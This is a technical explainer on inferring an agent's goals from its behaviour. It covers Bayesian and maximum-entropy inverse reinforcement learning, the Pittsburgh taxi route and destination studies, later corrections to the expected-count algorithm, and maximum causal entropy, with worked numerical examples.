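# Inferring goals from behaviour: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and goal-inference terms in agent objectives

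## Recovering a goal from behaviour as an inverse problem

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does, whether the agent is a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Several fields study this problem under different names. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* entry lists "intent recognition", "plan recognition" and "inverse optimal control" as synonyms. Economists estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their work alongside the machine-learning literature. These fields all treat the goal as a hidden cause and the behaviour as evidence about it.

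People regularly infer goals from behaviour. An office worker walks to a fork in the corridor, with the kitchen five steps to the left and the printer five steps to the right. She turns left. A colleague who sees this concludes that she probably wants coffee, because somebody who wanted the printer would seldom turn left. He also draws on what he knew before she moved: it is eleven o'clock, when she usually has coffee.

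Knowing her goal helps the colleague predict what she will do when the surroundings change, which memorising her movements doesn't. If builders block the left-hand corridor tomorrow, an observer who knows about the coffee can predict a detour. The same reasoning works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route recommendations by 16–24% on a global measure of quality.

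### From goal to behaviour

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the worker is standing), a set of actions (which way she steps) and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most definitions also include a reward function, which gives each state or action a number, and a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) leaves the reward out of the definition, which is more convenient for inverse problems because the reward is the unknown.

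A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it passes through, and the probability of that trajectory is a product with one pair of factors per step. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes it essentially like this:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

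A goal can be as simple as a target state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a goal-conditioned reward that is 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. A full reward function can also express trade-offs, such as wanting a short route but disliking hills.

Much of what follows also uses Q\*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the worker wants to reach the kitchen and each step gives her a reward of −1. At the fork, turning left has a Q\* of −5. Turning right has a Q\* of −7, because she wastes one step going the wrong way and another coming back.

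In the forward problem, the goal is given as a reward in a Markov decision process, and the task is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward. Planning algorithms solve this problem when the transition probabilities are known, and reinforcement learning solves it by trial and error when they aren't. The inverse problem is to infer the goal from the behaviour τ.

### Bayes' rule, and the term that matters

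Bayes' rule turns one direction into the other:

p(g | τ) ∝ p(τ | g) p(g)

The left side is the goal posterior, the probability of goal g after the observer has seen the trajectory. On the right, p(g) is the prior, here the colleague's knowledge of the worker's habits. The likelihood, p(τ | g), is the probability that an agent with goal g would have produced this trajectory. The product on the right is only proportional to (∝) the posterior, so the observer computes it for every candidate goal and divides each result by their sum to make the probabilities add up to one.

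Substituting the product formula for the likelihood simplifies things. The transition probabilities describe the corridor, and the corridor is the same whatever the worker wants. Those factors are therefore identical for every goal and cancel, as does the starting state if it carries no information about the goal. What remains is

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Inferring a goal therefore depends on a model of how an agent with that goal chooses its actions. If we assume that people always act optimally, a single absent-minded step to the right gives the kitchen a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If we assume that they act at random, the posterior stays equal to the prior. A usable likelihood has to fall between these extremes, and much of the difference between methods in this field is where they place it.

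### Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

Even if the colleague had watched for years and knew the worker's policy exactly, she could not deduce the worker's reward function from it. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

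Excluding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that explain the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy, and neither does adding the same amount to every state's reward in a discounted problem that never ends. Some of the alternatives are also sensible hypotheses about what the expert values. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an expert keeps steering back to a state s₁, where its preferred action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert would behave the same way whether it valued s₁ itself, or valued s₂ or s₃ and used s₁ as a good place from which to get there.

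Ng and Russell proposed breaking ties between rewards by choosing the one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. This gives one answer but doesn't show how many others fit about as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the underlying difficulty back to a 1998 paper by Russell. Later work, discussed in the last case, has identified which rewards an observer can tell apart.

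### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir dropped the search for a single answer and computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward (it isn't exploring, say) and that its policy does not change over time. Each observed action then counts as a separate piece of evidence, and they made an action exponentially more likely the higher its Q\*. Written out with its normalising sum, this is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice:

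π(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q\*(s, a′; R))

The parameter β (they write α) measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At the fork, where the wrong turn costs 2, β = 1 gives the worker an 88% chance of turning towards her goal. The chance is 50% with β = 0 and 99.8% with β = 3.

If the colleague thinks the kitchen and the printer equally likely beforehand, a left turn at β = 1 raises his probability for the kitchen to 88%. If he starts at 80% for the kitchen and she turns right, his probability for the printer rises from 20% to about 65%. He now favours the printer, but only moderately, and another step in the same direction would make the printer more likely still.

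Economists derived the same softmax formula in a different way and call it the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields interpret it differently. In the economic models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the analyst cannot see everything that affects them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness is part of the agent's own policy. A low β may therefore mean that the agent chooses carelessly or that the observer is missing information, and the formula alone can't be used to tell which. The Q in Rawat and Rust's version also allows for randomness in future choices, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's assumes perfect play after the current action.

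This likelihood partly resolves the degeneracy. An agent with zero reward everywhere has no reason to prefer left to right, so the model gives each turn at the fork a probability of one half. If the worker turns left ten mornings in a row, the zero reward gives that record a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while "wants the kitchen" with β = 1 gives it about 28%. The data now count heavily against the zero reward, which a test of optimality alone could not rule out. Some ambiguities remain, because the predictions do not change if every reward is doubled and β is halved, or if a constant is added to all the Q-values in a state.

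Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(α ΣQ\*), with the sum taken over the observed state–action pairs. They treat the normaliser as a constant, but the softmax's normalising sum over actions depends on the reward. Without that sum, a reward function becomes more probable merely by being high everywhere, since that raises every Q\*. Under their uniform prior, the most probable reward function assigns the maximum reward to every state, which does not explain the observed behaviour. They estimate the reward by the posterior mean rather than the peak, so it is hard to judge how much this harms the estimate in practice. Keeping the sum over actions in the formula removes the problem.

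Knowledge can also enter through the prior. For problems with a definite target, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low reward and a few have high reward. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. Another theorem shows that an observer who wants to act on the inferred reward need only average the reward over the posterior and behave optimally for that average, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

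Computing the average exactly is too hard, so they sampled reward functions by a random walk over a grid, keeping track of the optimal policy along the way. They tested this on randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect experts: a learner stopped before it converged and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and the policies it produced lost less value. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because Ng and Russell's assumes the expert is optimal, although experts are usually imperfect in practice.

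### Measuring what an observer learns

Several of the later methods need a number for how much a trajectory reveals about a goal. The standard one comes from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity is

H = −Σ p ln p

summed over its possible outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes can have. Odds of 88 to 12 have an entropy of 0.365, and a certainty has 0.

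Mutual information is the average drop in one variable's entropy when another is observed. Before the worker reaches the fork, a colleague who doesn't know where she is heading has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about her goal. After she turns either way, he has 0.365 nats left (at β = 1), so the mutual information between goal and turn is 0.328 nats. Knowing her goal would likewise reduce his uncertainty about her turn by 0.328 nats. At β = 0 the mutual information is zero, because a random turn is no evidence of her goal, and as β grows it approaches the full 0.693 nats.

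### Exploring before there is a reward

In much of what follows, the agent has no task reward, at least at first. This is usually called "reward-free exploration", a term with two senses that are easy to confuse.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal sense of reward-free exploration. An agent first collects trajectories without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the stored data alone. The data must therefore suffice for any reward function. The motivation is that engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error until they get the behaviour they want, and collecting new data after each adjustment is wasteful.

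For each state and time step, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being there and runs an existing reinforcement learning method to find policies that reach it. It then runs policies picked at random from all those it has found, records what happens, and estimates the transition probabilities from the record. When a real reward is given, it passes these estimates to an ordinary planner. The algorithm doesn't need good data on states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect any policy's value.

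This generality requires more experience. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a permitted error of ε, they proved that any such method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. When the reward is known, only about SAH²/ε² are needed, so for 100 states the difference is roughly a hundredfold. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the extra experience as an initial requirement that the agent can spread over many later tasks. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the extra factor disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

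The broad sense covers any learning without a task reward, usually in the hope that it will help with later tasks. Murphy divides these methods into ones that reward the agent for learning about its environment and ones that reward it for mastering skills or reaching goals it has set itself. They generally have no guarantee that covers every future reward, and they typically produce a set of behaviours rather than a dataset. The two senses overlap, since Jin and colleagues' algorithm also practises reaching each state. Most of the cases below fit the broad sense.

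### Putting the inference into the objective

Up to this point the observer has been outside the behaviour, looking on. But an agent can also choose its actions with the inference in mind. A goal-inference term is a part of an agent's objective whose value depends on how well a goal can be inferred from behaviour. A typical form is

expected task reward + λ × E[ln p(g | τ)]

where the task reward may be missing altogether. With a positive λ the agent gains by making its goal easy to read, and with a negative λ by hiding it. If the observer computes the posterior correctly, the average of ln p(g | τ) equals the mutual information between goal and trajectory minus the entropy of the goals (in the corridor, 0.328 − 0.693 = −0.365). When the mix of goals is fixed, then, raising this term and raising the mutual information are the same thing.

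The formula doesn't specify whose goal g is or who infers it. The goal may be an arbitrary label given to the agent at the start of an episode, which a discriminator trained alongside the agent infers. It may be the agent's actual destination, which a person infers by watching the agent move. Or it may be the goal of a demonstrator or a person who needs help, in which case the agent infers it.

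## Predicting taxi drivers' routes and destinations

A taxi's route depends on where the driver is going and which roads the driver prefers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred both from GPS recordings of taxis in Pittsburgh. They started with finished trips, where the destination is known and the route shows which roads the driver preferred among those that led there. With an estimate of these preferences, an observer can use Bayes' rule to predict where an unfinished trip will end from the route so far.

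Both steps need a likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir built theirs from the probabilities of individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues instead assigned probabilities to whole routes, and their formula became the standard likelihood for this kind of inference.

### Matching the drivers' mileage

The model represents the road network as a Markov decision process. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The process is deterministic, so a driver who chooses a turn always reaches the segment it leads to. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further costs arise.

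A list of features describes each route, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. If f(τ) stands for the list of totals along route τ, the reward is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ·f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

The weights θ are the drivers' unknown preferences. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination, so trips to many places can contribute to one estimate.

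Their first requirement is that the model reproduce the drivers' average feature counts, written f̃:

Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxis, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The model should produce the same totals, on average, for trips between the same endpoints. Because the reward is linear in the features, two sets of routes with the same average counts earn the same average reward under any weights, as Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004. A model that matches the counts therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if nobody knows what those standards are.

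However, many different distributions over routes match the same counts. In the companion paper's example, a model could match the totals but make useless predictions if it predicted that a driver would avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip would drive in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges.

### The distribution with the highest entropy

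To choose among the matching distributions, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. It recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, because any other would favour some routes for reasons that the data do not supply. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1.

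The standard way to solve it is with Lagrange multipliers. Each feature constraint gets a multiplier θₖ, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one gets a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

−ln p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.

So ln p(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to one:

p(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all possible routes τ′.

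The multipliers are the reward weights. The resulting distribution is again the Boltzmann-rational formula, applied to whole routes. It follows from the matching requirement and the entropy principle, without a separate assumption about how people choose. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.72. The scale of the weights takes the place of β.

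The partition function Z isn't always finite, because a road network contains loops and so has infinitely many routes to any destination. Suppose that each segment leads on to three others. The number of routes then roughly triples with every extra segment, so Z is finite only if each segment cuts a route's weight to less than a third, which requires a reward below about −1.1 per segment. Rewards closer to zero make Z infinite, even if they are all negative. Ziebart and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward weights cannot have this problem when the observed trips all end, but a training run can still reach weights that do. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in practice. Training error jumped sharply when rewards came close to zero, and the team controlled this by carefully choosing the starting point,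 learning rate and stopping rule.

### Learning the weights

The weights that solve the entropy problem are also the ones that make the observed trips most probable. For trips between one pair of endpoints, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z is the model's own expected feature count, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ p(τ | θ) f(τ),

or observed counts minus expected counts. If the taxis use more interstate than the model predicts, the interstate weight goes up. When the two counts agree, the gradient is zero and the matching requirement holds. The log-likelihood has no lesser peaks in a deterministic network, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

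Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with a small map of three routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a first road and separate later, while route 3 leaves A on its own road. If all three earn the same reward, each has a probability of one third. Now suppose that only route 3 uses the interstate and that half the drivers take it. The observed count is 0.5 interstate trips per driver and the expected count is 0.333. The gradient is the difference, 0.167, so the interstate weight increases until it reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The routes then have probabilities in the ratio 1:1:2, which gives route 3 its observed share of one half.

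On a real map, there are far too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected counts with two sweeps through the network. For trips to a single destination, the procedure is:

1. Backward pass. Set Z to 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Then repeatedly replace each other state's value with Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), where r(s, a) is the reward of turn a and s′ is the segment it leads to. After enough repetitions, Z(s) is the total weight of all routes from s to the destination.
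2. Turn probabilities. Set π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).
3. Forward pass. Start with a probability of 1 at the origin and send it through the network according to the turn probabilities, adding up the expected visits to each segment.
4. Multiply the visits by each segment's features to get the expected counts, and subtract these from the observed counts.

In the three-route map, let route 3 have a cost of 2, and let the shared road and each road after the split have a cost of 1. The backward pass gives the split a Z of 2e⁻¹ = 0.736. At A, the shared road contributes e⁻¹ × 0.736 = 0.271 and route 3 contributes e⁻² = 0.135, for a total of 0.406. The probability of taking the shared road is 0.271/0.406, or two thirds. The forward pass divides this equally at the split, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third.

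### Why the model normalises over whole routes

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood gives different probabilities on the same map. Their model compares actions by Q\*, and the best continuations of the two roads out of A are equally good, so each road gets 50%. Route 3 is the only route on its road, so it gets the full 50%, while routes 1 and 2 share the other road and get 25% each. The probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

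Researchers who label word sequences had already found this problem and named it label bias. Action-by-action normalisation compares each option only with the others at the same turn, so routes through parts of the map with many branches lose probability. This can make a worse route more probable than better ones. If route 3's reward is 0.5 lower than that of the other two routes, the action-based model gives it a probability of 38% and the others 31% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives it 23% and the others 38% each.

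The maximum-entropy model also produces turn probabilities, but it avoids the bias because it calculates the value of the road ahead differently. Writing V(s) for ln Z(s), each turn has probability exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving exp(R(τ)) divided by Z at the origin. Q\* doesn't cancel in this way because it counts only the best onward route, while V counts them all. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that transport economists use the same recursion in a route-choice model called recursive logit.

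Counting every route separately also has a drawback. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by a detour around one block, a driver might well regard them as a single option, and then it would be better to predict 25% for each of them and 50% for the third route. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with 77 people who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more that closely resembled the right-hand one. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

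Bobu and colleagues' alternative divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths surround it. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed figure, whereas 23% did. The second group had only 37 people and the grid was very simple, so the study is little guide to the size of the effect on real roads. It does show that a likelihood can give wrong predictions when it counts near-copies as separate alternatives. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections for overlapping routes that transport researchers have developed for the same reason.

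### The Pittsburgh study

Ziebart and colleagues recorded GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years. The researchers fitted the GPS points to a map of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, and split the recordings into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. This rule suits taxis poorly because dropping off a passenger can look like waiting at a long red light. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used 20% of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

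Their model had 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. To save computing time and limit loops in the routes, they trained it on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every possible path. Each method then predicted the route of a test trip, given its origin and destination.

| Method | Average distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
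|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning, a 2006 method, looks for weights under which the observed route scores better than all others by a clear margin. It gives no probabilities, and it works poorly when drivers are imperfect and no weights make their routes clearly best. The action-based model uses the same likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir used.

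Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. Most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning preferences at all. The action-based weights raised the distance matched by 5.4 percentage points, and maximum entropy added about one more. Its advantage is clearer in the last column, where, if the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. This column matters most for goal inference because Bayes' rule uses the probability of a route, not just which route is most likely.

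The companion paper added the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, and gave each road segment its own feature. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips had at least 90% of their distance matched. That version was trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra features alone.

Barnes and colleagues repeated the comparison fifteen years later on far more data. In nine metropolitan areas, they counted how often each method predicted a driver's route exactly. With a simple linear reward, maximum entropy and a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning both scored 45.2%, and a maximum-margin method scored 42.4%. With their largest reward model, maximum entropy scored 50.1% on car trips and the Bayesian method scored 49.9%, but the Bayesian method was slightly ahead for mopeds and scooters. Maximum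 entropy therefore kept its advantage over maximum-margin planning on the larger dataset, but its advantage over the Bayesian method, which normalises action by action, almost disappeared, at least for predicting the exact route.

The most accurate method Barnes and colleagues studied was a hybrid that weighs all routes for the next 10 steps and assumes the best route after that. It trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and simplifying the rest of the route.

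These methods can predict well without recovering what drivers want. In Nottingham, the Google map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The largest model compensated for this error by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, which doesn't mean that drivers like the gate. Tran and colleagues warn of the same problem with tolls, because drivers who avoid a toll road may dislike the price, but they may also have a school deadline or lack information.

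### Inferring the destination of an unfinished trip

Suppose that an observer has watched a taxi drive from A to B and wants to know where it is going. The probability of this stretch, given a destination d, is the sum of the probabilities of all complete routes to d that begin with it. Each of those routes has a weight that splits into a part for the observed stretch and a part for the rest, so

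p(τ_AB | d) = exp(θ·f(τ_AB)) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d),

where Z(B→d) is the total weight of all routes from B to d. The first factor is the same for every destination and cancels. With Bayes' rule, the posterior becomes

p(d | τ_AB) ∝ p(d) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d).

The ratio measures how much closer the driver has come to d. If one route to d is much better than the rest, the ratio is roughly exp(cost from A to d − cost from B to d). Suppose the observed stretch has a cost of 3. For a destination straight ahead, the remaining cost has fallen by 3, so the ratio is about 20. For a destination directly behind, the remaining cost has risen by 3, so the ratio is about 0.05. With equal priors, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the destination ahead. Two destinations straight ahead get the same ratio, so only the prior can separate them. In one of Ziebart and colleagues' examples, a taxi heads west, which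 nearly rules out three eastern destinations, and the prior largely determines how the remaining probability divides between the two western ones.

They tested the method on trips that ended at one of five locations in the city, with a prior based on how often each was the destination in the training data. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of the route observed, up to about 40%. Accuracy was roughly 40 to 90%, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The test was narrow because the model was given a short list that always included the true destination, and they didn't compare the method with any other.

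*Navigate Like a Cabbie* also reports a harder test, in which the model had no complete list of possible destinations. For 1,881 trips outside the training data, each method predicted the destination as a point on the map, using only part of the route and no information about how much of the trip remained. The rivals were a Markov model, which relies on how often drivers made each turn in the past, and Predestination, an earlier system that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers take efficient routes. The table shows the prediction error in kilometres for one of the better versions of each rival.

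| Method | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, 80 × 80 grid, average location | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, most likely destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, average location | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

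The maximum-entropy model was most useful early in a trip, when Ziebart and colleagues used the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations. Later in the trip, Predestination was about as good. Averaging reduces the distance error, but the average point may be somewhere no driver would go. Even with 90% of the trip observed, the errors were above 3 km. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to predict because they visit many more places than ordinary motorists do.

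### How the partition function changes the inference

The denominator Z(A→d) does not affect which route is best for a known destination, but when the goal is unknown, it can determine which goal is most probable. In the example below, an agent can produce three trajectories and has one of two goals that the observer initially considers equally likely.

| Trajectory | Reward under goal 1 | Probability under goal 1 | Reward under goal 2 | Probability under goal 2 |
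|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 2 | 0.468 | 2 | 0.787 |
| τ₂ | 2 | 0.468 | 0 | 0.107 |
| τ₃ | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.107 |

Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the partition functions are

Z₁ = 7.39 + 7.39 + 1 = 15.78 and Z₂ = 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39.

The observer sees τ₁, which earns 2 under either goal, so comparing rewards alone would leave the odds at 50 to 50. The likelihood of τ₁ is 7.39/15.78 = 0.468 under goal 1 and 7.39/9.39 = 0.787 under goal 2, which gives a posterior of 0.37 for goal 1 and 0.63 for goal 2. Seeing τ₁ favours goal 2 because it is the only good option under that goal, whereas an agent with goal 1 would choose the equally good τ₂ about half the time.

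The result depends on τ₂, a trajectory the agent did not take. If τ₂ were impossible, both partition functions would be 8.39 and the posterior would return to 50 to 50. Bobu and colleagues' objection therefore matters for inferring goals as well as for predicting routes. If the observer divides the alternatives more finely and lists two near-identical versions of τ₂, Z₁ rises to 23.17 and Z₂ to 10.39. The probability of goal 1 then falls from 0.37 to 0.31, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

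If the observer sees τ₃, which earns nothing under either goal, the same arithmetic again gives a posterior of 0.37 for goal 1 and 0.63 for goal 2. This poor choice is more surprising under goal 1 because the agent passed up two good options.

### Computing the expected counts exactly

Learning the weights depends on the expected feature counts, and the usual way of computing them contains an error. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision compute the counts only approximately, as do the implementations available online, which largely follow them. Ziebart confirmed this to them for the published algorithms.

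Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to a completely random state. The published forward pass then predicts the same number of visits to every state, whatever the reward is. The model's formula makes trajectories through high-reward states more probable, so the two are inconsistent. The formula is also wrong in such a world, because it lets an agent's reward influence the outcome of chance events. The proof doesn't apply to deterministic roads.

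In Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm, a forward pass computes α, the total weight of all the ways to reach state s in a given number of steps. A backward pass computes β, the total weight of all the ways to continue from the next state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ at that point is α times the weight of the move times β, divided by Z. Adding these probabilities over all time steps gives the exact counts.

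Trips of different lengths need separate backward passes, so the running time grows with the square of the longest trip's length. To avoid this, Snoswell and colleagues add a dummy state with zero reward and pad each shorter trip with visits to it, so that all trips are the same length. The running time then grows only in proportion to that length. On small test problems, padding made the program about 10 to 100 times faster.

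The researchers compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid on which the agent often slips in an unintended direction. Each algorithm learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much value an agent would lose by following the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the 2010 version. The proof gives reason to expect a large difference on FrozenLake because movement there is random.

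A second comparison used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm's distance match was about a tenth of that achieved by choosing the shortest route. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh result, where maximum entropy beat the fastest route by six percentage points. Randomness cannot explain the difference, since Porto's roads are deterministic too.

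Differences in how the two groups ran the algorithm may be responsible. The Pittsburgh study trained on a restricted class of sensible paths. The 2008 pseudocode also starts its backward pass without treating the destination differently from other states. The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* instead sets Z to 1 only at the destination and combines weights from both ends, much as the exact algorithm does. On deterministic roads, this version approaches the exact counts as the number of repetitions grows. The Porto result is therefore a good reason not to run the 2008 pseudocode as printed, but it is weaker evidence against the Pittsburgh results.

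## Correcting the model for chance events

The 2008 model suits roads, which are deterministic, but in many other settings the same action can lead to different results. A robot's wheels may slip, or a repair may fail to fix the car. To cover such cases, the 2008 paper multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

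Snoswell and colleagues note that this formula was justified in 2008 by a heuristic argument, not a rigorous derivation from the maximum-entropy principle. It weights lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 0.5, so an agent that wants reward should usually choose the safe action, but the 2008 formula predicts that it will usually gamble.

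| Trajectory | Reward | Chance of this outcome | Weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | e¹ = 2.72 | 14.7% |
| Gamble and win | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.84 | 80.4% |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90 | 4.9% |

The model predicts that the agent will gamble about 85% of the time. It also predicts that 94% of the gambles will win, although the true figure is 10%. The chance of winning would have to fall to about 1.2% for the model to assign equal probability to the two actions.

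Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the error as, in effect, letting the modelled agent choose the outcome it wants from a chance event, with a penalty of ln p for an outcome of probability p. A win has probability 0.1, so the penalty is ln 0.1, or −2.3. This reduces the prize of 5 to 2.7, which is still much better than the safe payoff of 1.

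An observer who uses this formula will also misjudge goals. Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want the payoff or not care about it, and that an agent who doesn't care picks each action half the time. Seeing the agent gamble raises the probability that it wants the payoff to 63%. If the gamble then loses, the observer wrongly treats the bad luck as evidence about what the agent wanted, and the probability drops to about 10%, because the formula predicts that agents who want the payoff nearly always win.

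### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues first tried to correct the model in 2009, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They called their earlier treatment of random outcomes approximate and offered a new recursion. The printed formula has Z where it seems to need ln Z. With that change, it matches the recursion that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived a year later from a new principle, maximum causal entropy.

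Causal entropy measures the randomness of the agent's choices when each choice can depend only on what has happened so far:

H(A‖S) = E[−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The restriction to the past matters. An observer who already knows that the agent received 5 can be certain that it gambled, but the agent had no such information when it chose. (A measure of goal-directedness in the last case also builds on this quantity.)

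Ziebart and colleagues kept the requirement that the model match the observed feature counts, held the transition probabilities at their true values, and looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy. As in 2008, the multipliers on the feature constraints become the reward weights. For fixed weights the observed counts are a constant, so the policy has to maximise

E[R(τ)] + H(A‖S).

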